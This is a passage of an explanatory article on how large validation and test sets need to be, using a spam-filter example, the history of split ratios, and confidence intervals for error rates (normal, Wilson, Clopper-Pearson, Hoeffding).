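# How large held-out validation and test sets need to be when data are plentiful

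## Why are data divided into training, validation and test sets?

Machine learning makes programs from examples. In its most common form, supervised learning, a developer collects examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. People then use the model on new examples that have no labels. To estimate how often it will be wrong on those, developers withhold some labelled examples from the algorithm and score the finished model on them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

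Developers usually divide data into three sets. The algorithm fits the model's parameters to the training set. Developers then compare candidate models on the validation set, also called the development or dev set, and choose one. They measure the chosen model on the test set. The validation and test sets together are called held-out data.

Suppose an email provider wants a spam filter and has 10,000 messages that its staff have labelled as spam or legitimate. Its developers are considering four candidates. Two are nearest-neighbour filters, which compare a new message with all the stored training messages. One copies the label of the most similar message, and the other takes a majority vote among the 15 most similar. The third candidate adds up a learned weight for each word in the message, and the fourth is a small neural network.

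### Why training error is too low

Suppose the developers fitted all four filters on the full 10,000 messages and then counted each filter's mistakes on those same messages. The filter that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour would make none, because the stored message most similar to any training message is that message itself. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses this case to show that training error can be zero however badly a filter does on new mail.

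Filters that store no messages have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose half the messages are spam, and 3,200 rare words unrelated to spam each appear in exactly five messages. The chance that all five are spam is 1 in 32, so about 100 of these words will look like perfect signs of spam. An algorithm that gives them weight will classify some training messages correctly by chance, but the weights won't help with new mail. The more freedom the algorithm has, the more of these coincidences it can fit. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye.

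A thought experiment, also from Seldin, shows which scores have this defect. It replaces one message in the set used for scoring with a fresh message from the same source. If that set was the training set, the algorithm would produce a slightly different filter, because the original filter had adapted to the removed message. If the set had no part in producing the filter, the filter stays the same, and the old and fresh messages are interchangeable.

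### True error and its estimate

The true error of a filter, written e, is the error rate it would have on unlimited new messages from the same source. As a probability,

$$e = P(f(X) \neq Y),$$

where X is a message, Y its correct label and f(X) the label that the filter gives it. Nobody can observe e. What the developers can do is run the filter on n held-out messages and work out the share it gets wrong:

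$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{mistakes on the held-out messages}}{n}.$$

The filter has probability e of being wrong on each held-out message, so the estimate ê is unbiased, meaning that it equals e on average. It will be too high for some samples of messages and too low for others.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from e. If the developers held out a single message, ê would be either 0% or 100%, and it would still be unbiased. Seldin treats each held-out message as a flip of a coin that lands on "mistake" with probability e, and asks how many flips it takes to estimate e well enough.

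The provider may not care about a plain count of mistakes, since losing a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through. The same definitions work for other measures of loss. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed mainly at biomedical researchers, defines the target as the average loss over the population the model will meet in use, and the estimate as the average loss over the sample. Error rate is the average loss when each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct prediction a loss of 0.

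### One choice and one final measurement

The developers shuffle the messages and put 8,000 in the training set, 1,000 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set. They fit each candidate on the 8,000 and score it on the validation messages. Suppose the results come out like this:

| Candidate | Error on 8,000 training messages | Error on 1,000 validation messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, 1 message | 0.0% | 6.1% |
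| Nearest neighbour, 15 messages | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Word weights | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Small neural network | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Going by training error, the provider would have picked the worst filter of the four. Going by validation error, it picks the network.

The developers still shouldn't publish 2.4% as the network's error. The validation error of any single filter is an unbiased estimate of its true error, but they chose the network because its validation error was the lowest, and the lowest score tends to be partly due to luck. This effect grows with the number of candidates. Seldin calls this one of the most difficult ideas in the subject for newcomers. To get an unbiased estimate, the developers run the network once on the 1,000 test messages, which they have not used until now. It makes 27 mistakes, so they estimate its true error at 2.7%.

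Choosing a model and measuring its performance are separate tasks. Sheldon (2014), in the university lecture *Methodology*, illustrates both with the US Postal Service, which uses a classifier to tell a 4 from a 9. If every mistake costs a dollar, the service needs to measure how often the classifier makes mistakes to set next year's budget. It also needs to compare the classifier's possible settings to find the one that will make the fewest mistakes. Neither the measurement nor the comparison can be made on the data used for training.

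A test set stops giving an unbiased estimate of error once it is used to choose a filter. Suppose the provider starts with only the nearest-neighbour filters, chooses one on the validation set, and dislikes its test error. The developers then repeat the process with neural networks, find a lower test error, and ship the network for that reason. The network's test error is now biased in the same way as a validation error, because the developers used the test set to choose it. Seldin, who gives a similar example, lists three remedies: collect fresh data, keep some data unused from the start, or calculate a correction for the bias.

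The data also have to be split before any step that learns from them, including steps that don't look like training. Suppose the developers picked the 100 words most strongly associated with spam in all 10,000 messages, and only then divided them. The held-out labels would already have influenced the filter. The effect can be large when there are few examples and many features, because some features will match the labels by chance. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 60 random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. Measured accuracy is 93.3% when features are selected using all the cases, but 51.7%, close to chance, when they are selected using only the training part. With 8,000 training messages, the spam filter's accuracy would also be overestimated, but by much less.

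After choosing a model, many developers refit it on the training and validation data together, so that the 1,000 validation messages are also used for training. The refitted filter is probably a little better. But as Baygin and colleagues point out, if the test set was used only before refitting, nobody has measured the refitted filter, and the 2.7% applies to the earlier version.

### What the held-out messages must have in common with future mail

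All of this, like every formula for the precision of a test score, assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the population on which people will use the model. Sheldon pictures nature as a huge bag of examples. The developers draw theirs from it at random, and future examples come out in the same way.

The assumption that messages are independent, and that old and new ones come from the same population, can fail in either part. Independence fails if 40 of a spam filter's test messages are near-copies from one advertising campaign. The filter will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so the 40 carry little more information than one. The populations differ if spammers change their wording next month, or if the 10,000 messages all came from one company's mailboxes. Baygin and colleagues advise researchers to decide first what will be new when the model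 goes into use. For example, a model is easier to test on recordings from patients in its training data than on recordings from new patients, but only a test on new patients supports a claim about new patients.

How the developers divide the data also matters. If the examples are independent draws, their order has no meaning and any division will do. But a real file may be sorted alphabetically or by sender, so Seldin recommends shuffling before the split unless the order carries information worth keeping. The order in which emails arrive arguably does, because training a spam filter on earlier messages and testing it on later ones gives some idea of how it will cope with change, which a shuffled split would hide.

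Published benchmarks often meet the assumption only roughly. *HR-Merge* (2026), a paper on merging several trained models into one, makes the assumption a formal condition of its guarantee, but notes that it holds only approximately when a benchmark's validation set was taken from the training data and its test set was released separately.

### Two demands on the same messages

Each message can be used either to train the filter or to measure its error. More training messages generally give a better filter, and more held-out messages give a better measurement. Seldin considers the two extremes. If developers hold out one of 10,000 messages, the filter is as good as it can be, but the measurement is worthless. If they train on one message and hold out 9,999, they can measure the error very precisely, but the filter gives every message the same label.

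The competition for data gets worse when the held-out data have more than one use. *HR-Merge* uses the same validation data to set a group of weights and then to choose another setting, which breaks the paper's guarantee. Splitting the validation data between the two steps would restore the guarantee but leave each step with half the examples.

When data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation lets developers use every example for both training and evaluation. They divide the data into k equal parts, or folds, train on all but one, score on the remaining one, repeat until each fold has been used for scoring, and average the scores. In an example of Sheldon's with five folds, the accuracies are 85%, 83%, 91%, 88% and 84%, which average 86.2% (the slide has 88.2%, a slip). With a single split, the developers would have seen only one of those numbers, and which one would have depended on luck. *Evaluating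 Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring five folds to one 80:20 split. To choose a model, developers compute the average for each candidate and then fit the best one on all the data. Seldin describes this procedure as fairly robust in practice but without theoretical guarantees in its standard form. The drawback is the number of training runs. Four candidates and five folds take 20 runs. If the developers also want an unbiased measurement of the chosen model, they need a second, outer loop of folds around the first, which by the formula in Baygin and colleagues brings the total to 5 × (5 × 4 + 1) = 105 runs. That many runs are practical for a filter that trains in seconds, but not for a model whose single training run occupies a large computing cluster for weeks. Developers of such models usually have enough data that one held-out set will do.

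The size of a held-out set can be given as a count or as a fraction of the data. The provider's test set is n = 1,000 messages out of N = 10,000, so the held-out fraction γ = n/N is 10%. The precision of the error estimate ê depends on the count, because ê is an average over n messages and N does not appear in it. If the provider had 10 million labelled messages, a test set of 1,000 would be 0.01% of the data and would measure a filter's error just as precisely. Keeping to 10% would give a test set of a million. Whether that million would be more useful for training depends on how much the filter still gains from extra examples.

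When a dataset is small, a reasonable hold-out percentage can leave too few cases to test a model reliably. In a teaching example from Baygin and colleagues, a 15% hold-out comes to 18 cases, of which about three should be positive. Across 20 random splits, accuracy ranges from 77.8% (14 of 18 correct) to 94.4% (17 of 18). The highest score can even come from a split with only one positive case, which gives almost no evidence of whether the model can detect positives. Baygin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report absolute counts along with percentages.

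### When the "test" set does the choosing

Researchers do not always use "validation" as defined above. Many use it for the final measurement, in keeping with the ordinary meaning of "validate", which is to confirm. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* examines 201 papers on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them (58.7%) "validation" meant tuning, in 74 (36.8%) it meant final testing, and in 9 (4.5%) it meant both. Readers of this literature therefore have to check the methods section to learn whether a "validation accuracy" comes from tuning or final testing, and this information may be missing. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care* reviews 90 studies of AI in primary care and finds that only 9 reported on all three sets, while 49 did not describe them.

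Swapping the names of the validation and test sets does no harm if researchers use one set to choose a model and the other only to measure its final accuracy. Often they have used the same set for both. In metric learning, which trains models to place similar images close together, scores had risen steadily when *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) examined how researchers had obtained them. Most papers divided the data in two, with no validation set. The researchers checked accuracy on the test set at regular intervals during training and reported the best value. Each check amounts to testing another candidate model, so after 50 checks the reported result is the highest of 50 scores, which is partly due to luck. The practice continued after this criticism. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) discusses a published paper on recognising gestures for rescue drones,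 which states that its authors kept the weights with the highest test accuracy.

Researchers sometimes have little choice but to tune and test their models on the same data. ImageNet, for years the standard collection of photographs for comparing image classifiers, has a labelled validation set but no labelled test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that people therefore use the validation set as a test set, so they report results on the same images they used for tuning. An ImageNet accuracy obtained this way is a validation score, even if a paper calls it test accuracy, and is probably somewhat too high.

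## Where does the one-third rule come from, and how far has practice moved from it?

Around 1960, researchers who built machines to recognise letters and other patterns had to gather their own sample patterns, and they used some to design the machine and the rest to test it. Highleyman (1962), in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, worked out how to divide a sample of fixed size between design and testing, and concluded that at least half should be used for testing and that in some cases the test share should be a good deal larger than the design share.

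In *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), the source of a widely used method for building decision trees, Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone reported that people often held out a third instead. They said they knew of no theoretical justification for this choice. One of their main examples has 215 heart-attack patients, so a third would be about 72. They considered the loss of training data a minor difficulty in large samples, and preferred cross-validation for small ones.

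Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, also called the two-thirds to one-third split common, but objected that it wastes data because the algorithm never trains on a third of the examples. The larger the test set, the further the measured accuracy falls below what the algorithm would achieve with all the data. A smaller test set, however, gives a wider confidence interval (a range built to contain the true accuracy in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%). After more than half a million runs of two learning algorithms, Kohavi recommended choosing a model by ten-fold cross-validation, with about the same mix of labels in every fold.

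Kohavi's datasets were small by present standards. Kohavi considered 500 examples the minimum for testing, and found about 25 suitable datasets with more than 500 examples in the UC Irvine repository, a public collection. Holding out the customary third of a 1,500-example dataset gives exactly 500 test examples, while holding out a third of 150,000 gives 50,000, a hundred times Kohavi's minimum.

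Statisticians working on regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, often had even less data. Picard and Berk (1990) reviewed data splitting for regression and recommended holding out 25% to 50%, according to *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022). *Cross-Validating Regression Models in Marketing Research* (1993) counts more than 60 observations as a large sample. In that paper, the best share for validation is small below 20 observations, rises to about 40% for medium-sized samples, and falls again above 60.

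### 80:20 and the defaults in software

The 70:30 split is close to the one-third rule. The 80:20 split has a weaker basis. Joseph traces its justification to the Pareto principle, the observation that about 80% of effects often come from 20% of causes, and calls it "just a thumb-rule". The principle describes how unevenly things like wealth are spread, which is no reason to make the test set a fifth of the data. Joseph also lists theoretical and numerical studies whose recommended test shares run from a quarter to nearly all of the data, and sees no consensus among them.

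In *PRAISE*, a guide for scientists who do not program, Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026) likewise find no consensus, but they name 80:20 as the conventional two-way split and 64:16:20 as the conventional three-way split. The three-way split applies 80:20 twice, with developers setting aside 20% of the data for testing and then 20% of the remainder for validation.

Researchers who accept the split their software offers do not choose the ratio themselves. The splitting function in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, holds out 25% of the data by default. OpenML, a website where researchers share datasets and results, offers a ready-made evaluation procedure called *33% Holdout set*, which uses the traditional one-third.

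### Ng's case for a smaller share

Ng (2018) argues in *Machine Learning Yearning* that a development set has to be large enough to detect differences between the models a team is trying out. If one classifier is 90.0% accurate and another 90.1%, 100 examples cannot show which is better. Ng describes development sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples as common, and expects 10,000 to give a good chance of detecting a 0.1% improvement. That is optimistic, because a 0.1% improvement is a net gain of only ten examples out of 10,000, and two classifiers often disagree on far more than ten. Teams working on advertising or web search, where a gain of 0.01% can affect profits, may need much larger sets.

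The test set, unlike the validation set, is meant to give high confidence in the overall performance of the finished system. The number of examples needed for either set does not depend on how many the team has in total.

Ng therefore treats a 30% test set as a rule that works well for roughly 100 to 10,000 examples, with a 60:20:20 split when the team also needs a validation set. For a million examples, Ng's usual illustration is a 98:1:1 split, with 10,000 examples each for validation and testing. Beyond a million, the split might be 99.5:0.25:0.25. Between 10,000 examples split 70:30 and a million split 98:1:1, the test share falls from 30% to 1%, but the test set grows from 3,000 examples to 10,000.

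A 98:1:1 split would be a bad choice for a small dataset. One per cent of 10,000 examples is 100, which Ng gives as too few to distinguish two similar classifiers.

Some advice favors holding out a larger share when data are plentiful. In *How best to partition data into test and holdout samples?* (2016), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a correspondent cites a recommendation to hold out at least 20%, and 50% "if you have a lot of data". The correspondent was inclined to go further, with a small training sample and a larger test sample, so that researchers could explore the training data freely and use the test sample to expose spurious findings.

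The two recommendations make sense for different models. Ng observes that older methods such as logistic regression eventually stop improving with more data, while large neural networks continue to improve. Holding out half of a huge dataset therefore does little harm to a method that has stopped improving, but would probably make a large neural network less accurate.

Ng also objects to taking a random 30% of whatever data a team has as the test set. In one of the book's examples, a cat detector does well on a held-out 30% of pictures collected from websites but badly in the team's app, where users upload blurry, poorly lit photographs from their phones. Changing the ratio would not have helped, because the test pictures would still have come from websites.

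### The splits of some real datasets

Many datasets that researchers share come with a fixed split so that everyone can test on the same examples. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The ImageNet figures below are from its 2012 competition, which had 1,000 classes. The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, is a collection of mostly English text for training language models. It is 825 gibibytes (GiB, roughly a billion characters each), or about 1,250 GiB counting the sources EleutherAI chose to repeat.

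The last three rows are splits that researchers made for their own studies. *Evaluation of Ensemble Learning Techniques for handwritten OCR Improvement* (2025), on combining several programs that read handwriting, uses two collections, Duke and IAM. *Predicting Early Stages Of Alzheimer's Disease And Identifying Key Biomarkers* (2026) uses patient records.

| Data | Year of split | Training | Validation | Test | Held-out share |
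|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 | none | 10,000 | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 | none | 10,000 | 16.7% |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10.5% |
| The Pile | 2020 | about 1,250 GiB | about 1.25 GiB | about 1.25 GiB | 0.2% |
| Duke handwriting | 2025 | 4,400 | 943 | 944 | 30.0% |
| IAM handwriting | 2025 | 80,722 | 17,298 | 17,298 | 30.0% |
| Alzheimer's records | 2026 | 1,500 | none | 643 | 30.0% |

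MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no validation set, so careful users take one out of the training images. ImageNet has more than a million images, but its held-out share is still about five times the 2% in Ng's example. One reason is that it has 1,000 classes, so its 50,000 validation images come to only 50 per class. EleutherAI held out a far smaller share of The Pile, but each held-out set still contains more than a billion characters.

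In the handwriting study, the researchers chose a 70:15:15 split because the Duke collection is small. They reasoned that it needed a large test set, but that the training and validation sets could not be too small either. They then used the same ratio for IAM, which is about 18 times larger. Keeping IAM's validation and test sets at the sizes they accepted for Duke would have left about 32,700 more images for training, an increase of 40%.

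### What applied researchers do now

In many applied fields, datasets are still about as large as the old rules assumed. *Status and opportunities of machine learning applications in obstructive sleep apnea* (Araujo, Winger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 254 studies published between January 2018 and March 2023. Of these, 77% had at most 1,000 samples and only six had more than 10,000. The most common test share was 20% (28 studies), followed by 30% (26) and 50% (18). With 1,000 samples, those shares give test sets of 200, 300 and 500, while a 1% share would give 10.

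Researchers most often justify a split ratio by custom, but they cite custom for held-out sets of very different sizes. *Improving airport security with IoT-powered deep learning methods for threat detection* calls 70:15:15 a "commonly accepted practice" and says that it suits the study's limited data. *EEG-Based ADHD Classification Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction and ResNet*, a study of brain-activity recordings, splits 50,000 samples 80:20 and describes that ratio as the most commonly used. *Deconstructability prediction for building using machine learning and ensemble feature selection techniques*, which predicts whether a building can be taken apart, acknowledges that no single ratio is best everywhere and adopts 75:25 because earlier studies did.

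The Alzheimer's researchers kept what they call the default 70:30 split so that others could compare their work on the same dataset. *Predicting Lethal Outcome (Cause) And Understanding Key Biomarkers* (2026), on heart attacks, gives the same justification in almost the same words for its split of 1,190 training records and 510 test records. But using the same ratio isn't enough for a close comparison, because two teams that each draw a random 30% will test on different patients. They need the same test records, which a published list would give them, as MNIST's fixed test set does.

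Researchers cite a lack of data as a reason for opposite choices of test share. *A predictive model for damp risk in english housing with explainable AI* defends a 30% test set as a good balance for smaller datasets, where overfitting (fitting coincidences in the training data) is a serious risk. *Enhancing Psychological Well-Being Assessment Through Data Mining* similarly suggests that small datasets may benefit from a test share of a third because it makes the evaluation more robust.

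Rony and Patman (2024), in *Standard Occupation Classifier*, had 8,511 hand-labelled job advertisements and chose a 90:10 split over 80:20 to leave more examples for training. But for the 2020 version of the British occupation codes, their table lists 7,874 training examples and 1,930 test examples, a split of about 80:20.

Both arguments describe a real drawback, and choosing a percentage cannot remove either one. *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome* studies how to learn from few recordings of a rare heart condition. Its main analysis used 25% of the data for training and 75% for testing, and a secondary analysis used a "conventional" 80:20 split. Highleyman's rule would allow the main split but not the conventional one.

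Some researchers try several ratios and keep the one with the best score. *A Sampling Strategy Benchmark for Machine-Learning-Based Seismic Liquefaction Prediction* (2025), a study of soil that behaves like a liquid during earthquakes, compared seven models at five ratios from 50:50 to 90:10 and settled on 80:20. The accuracy of one model, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), ranged from 80.0% to 94.0% across the ratios. Changing the ratio also changes which examples are in the test set, so part of that range is probably luck. Picking the ratio with the highest test score therefore favours lucky splits, and picking a model by its test score introduces the same bias.

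*Comparative Study of Machine Learning Models for Optimal Prediction of Printed-Line Features*, a study of 3D printing, reduces the effect of chance by repeating the split 60 times at each ratio and averaging the results. The researchers varied the test share from 10% to 40% and found the highest average correlation between predictions and measurements at 20%. The decline above 20% is expected because the training set shrinks. The rise from 10% to 20% is harder to explain, because a model trained on 90% of the data should do about as well as one trained on 80%, or slightly better. It may come from the way correlations behave in small test sets. The ratio with the highest score need not be the one that measures the model most accurately.

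*An advanced machine learning framework*, a study of metal alloys, compared test shares of 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% and found little difference. The best model explained between 99.1% and 99.4% of the variation in the test data at every share, though its errors grew slightly as the test share increased. The researchers kept their original 80:20 split.

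## How precise is an error rate measured on a test set of a given size?

The email provider's chosen spam filter made 27 mistakes on 1,000 test messages, so its developers estimated its true error rate at 2.7%. On another random 1,000 messages, it might have made 20 mistakes, or 35. The size of this variation depends on the number of test messages and the true error rate. The developers can calculate it because testing a finished filter on independent messages is like flipping a biased coin once per message.

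### The standard error

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, starts from the same coin as Seldin. Give each test message a score of 1 if the filter gets it wrong and 0 if the filter gets it right. The score is 1 with probability e, so its average is e. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

$$e(1-e)^2 + (1-e)e^2 = e(1-e).$$

The first term comes from the mistakes, which lie 1 − e above the average, and the second from the correct answers, which lie e below it. Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of mistakes on n messages has variance ne(1 − e). Dividing the count by n, to turn it into the error rate ê, divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between ê and e:

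$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

The developers don't know e, so they use their estimate of 2.7% in its place and get a standard error of 0.51 percentage points. When n is large, the possible values of ê follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around e, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The 95% confidence interval is therefore ê ± 1.96 SE, where 1.96 SE is the interval's half-width. For this filter, the half-width is 1.0 points and the interval runs from 1.7% to 3.7%.

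The formula doesn't include N, because the developers want to know the true error, and the messages left in the training set don't affect how precisely the test messages measure it. For a given e, 1,000 test messages measure the error equally precisely whether they come from 10,000 messages or 10 million. N affects precision only through e, which usually falls as the training set grows.

The table shows the half-widths for a model with a true error of 10% when the test set is a third of the data and when it is 1% of the data.

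| All examples (N) | Test set of one third | 95% half-width | Test set of 1% | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | ±3.2 points | 10 | ±18.6 points |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | ±0.32 points | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 10 million | 3,333,333 | ±0.03 points | 100,000 | ±0.19 points |

A 1% test set drawn from 1,000 examples contains only 10, too few to be useful. Drawn from 10 million, it contains 100,000 and measures a 10% error rate to within ±0.19 points. Holding out a third instead would narrow that to ±0.03 but take 3.2 million more examples away from training. At the same error rate, the formula gives ±6.9 points for a third of Breiman and colleagues' 215 heart-attack patients, ±2.6 for Kohavi's minimum of 500 test examples, and ±0.59 for the 10,000 in Ng's 98:1:1 split.

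### Half the width costs four times the examples

The half-width of the 95% confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so measuring the error twice as precisely takes a test set four times as large, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. At 10% error, going from 1,000 test examples to 4,000 narrows the half-width by 0.93 percentage points. Going from 100,000 to 400,000 requires a hundred times as many extra examples and narrows it by only 0.09 points.

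Solving for n gives the number of test examples needed for a half-width h:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{h^2}.$$

Measuring a 10% error rate to within ±1 point takes 3,458 test examples, while ±0.5 points takes 13,830 and ±0.1 points takes 345,744. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends the same calculation to people who build products on large language models. In its example, a system expected to be right 80% of the time needs about 246 test questions for ±5 points.

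The formula requires a value for e, which is the quantity the test is meant to measure. Guyon, Haralick and colleagues (1997), in *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*, called this a chicken-and-egg problem when choosing test sets for a large collection of handwriting. They used the approximate error rates of existing recognisers instead. A developer with no such figure can assume 50%, where e(1 − e) is largest. A 95% half-width of 1 point then requires 9,604 examples, the most for any error rate. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the same worst case to get 2,500 examples, but for a standard error of 1 point, which gives a 95% half-width of about 2 points. It adds that many popular benchmarks have test sets of roughly this size.

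### When the test set contains few mistakes

The table's interval of ±18.6 points is not believable. A model with a true error of 10% makes one mistake on average in ten examples. If it makes exactly one, the formula gives −8.6% to 28.6%, though an error rate can't be negative. If it makes none, which happens 35% of the time, ê and its estimated standard error are both zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, leaving no uncertainty about the error rate after only ten examples. Langford found both faults after training a decision tree on each of several UC Irvine datasets and computing the usual interval from its test error.

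The bell curve is a poor approximation when mistakes are rare. The distribution of the count is lopsided, because the count can't fall below zero but can rise well above its expected value. The count also moves in whole steps. With 20 test words, as the University of Groningen's *Confidence limits for a recognition rate* notes, a handwriting recogniser's score can change only by 5 percentage points at a time. The formula also uses ê in place of e in the standard error, so a model whose measured error rate is low by luck gets an interval that is too narrow.

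Martin and Hirschberg (1996), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II*, compare several textbook rules for when the normal approximation is safe. The strictest requires ne(1 − e) to be at least 10, which at 1% error means 1,010 examples. The most lenient needs only 396, at which the approximation assigns a probability of about 1 in 40 to a negative number of mistakes. They point out that safety depends on the number of mistakes rather than the size of the test set as such. 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, gives a similar rule of at least ten expected mistakes.

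Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 test sets for each at several sizes. With 100 examples, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, instead ran simulations with the true value fixed at levels from 50% to 95%. For the higher values and fewer than 50 examples, the interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and at some sizes 60% or less.

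A better method is the Wilson interval, which avoids putting ê into the standard error. It contains every value of e for which the observed ê lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that value of e. Solving this condition gives

$$\frac{\hat{e} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The middle of the interval is slightly closer to 50% than ê is, as if the test set had about four more examples and the model had got half of them wrong. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%.

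The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. If the model made k mistakes, the upper limit is the largest true error at which k or fewer mistakes would have at least a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the smallest true error at which k or more would have at least a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true error at least 95% of the time for every e and every n, and usually more often, because mistakes come in whole numbers and the probabilities rarely add up to exactly 2.5%.

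| Mistakes on the test set | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 1 of 10 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 27 of 1,000 | 1.7% to 3.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 9.4% to 10.6% | 9.4% to 10.6% |

Specialists disagree about whether to use Wilson or Clopper-Pearson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. *A Survey of Old and New Results for the Test Error Estimation* (Anguita, Ghelardoni and colleagues, 2013) argues that only Clopper-Pearson guarantees 95% coverage, since Wilson's occasionally falls below that. On width, *What Are the Odds?* (2024) reports that Clopper-Pearson can need fewer examples near 0% or 100% than a version of Wilson corrected for whole-number counts. *Performance metrics in machine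 learning* (2026) lists both as better than the normal approximation. Clopper-Pearson seems the right choice where understating the error would do harm, and Wilson is fine elsewhere. With thousands of test examples and a few dozen mistakes, the choice hardly matters.

Some test sets are still small even though text is plentiful, because expert questions and labels are expensive. One collection of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues list benchmarks for language models with 15 mathematics problems, 75 machine-learning competitions and 500 programming tasks. A model that solves 12 of 15 problems has a 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy of 55% to 93%.

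The sample-size formula is also inaccurate at this scale. For a model that is 95% accurate, it requires 19 examples for a margin of ±10 points. Anglin gives 31, using the Agresti-Coull interval, which simplifies Wilson's by adding two right and two wrong answers before applying the ordinary formula.

If a model makes no mistakes on n independent test examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. A model with true error rate e gets all n examples right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and the largest e that keeps this probability at 5% or more is very nearly ln(20)/n. With 95% confidence, then, no mistakes on 1,000 examples means a true error rate of at most 0.3%, and a developer who wants to show that the error rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 examples without a mistake. This limit is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson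 interval.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Theoretical work on machine learning often uses a formula that doesn't involve e. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) states that for n independent examples and any t > 0,

$$P(|\hat{e} - e| \geq t) \leq 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. This holds for every n and can be calculated before testing.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than the binomial formula. With 1,000 test examples, Hoeffding's half-width is 4.3 points whatever the error rate, while the binomial half-width, 1.96 standard errors, is 3.1 points at 50% error, 1.9 at 10% and 0.6 at 1%. To guarantee ±1 point, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 examples, nearly twice the 9,604 that the binomial formula gives in its worst case, 50% error, and more than five times the 3,458 it gives at 10% error. The gap grows as the error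 rate falls because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, and the actual variance is much smaller when a model is nearly always right.

Langford gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts no rain and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places its true error rate between 26% and 50%, while the exact binomial calculation places it between 30% and 47%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, lies inside Hoeffding's for any number of examples and mistakes. For a plain error rate, the only reason to use Hoeffding's inequality is therefore convenience.

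A looser approximation than the exact one, but one that still takes account of a low error rate, bounds the true error with probability 1 − δ by

$$\hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{e}\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for building datasets, uses this bound to set the size of test sets. For the spam filter's 27 mistakes in 1,000 and δ = 5%, the bound gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the true error rate. Hoeffding's one-sided bound gives 6.6%, and the exact calculation gives 3.7%.

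### Why low error rates need more examples

A low error rate takes fewer examples to measure to a given absolute precision. By the sample-size formula, a margin of ±1 percentage point takes 3,458 examples at 10% error but only 381 at 1%. However, an interval of 1% ± 1 point runs from 0% to 2%, which is too wide to be useful. People usually want to know a good model's error rate to within some fraction of its value.

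Dividing the standard error by e gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\text{SE}}{e} = \sqrt{\frac{1-e}{en}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{en}}.$$

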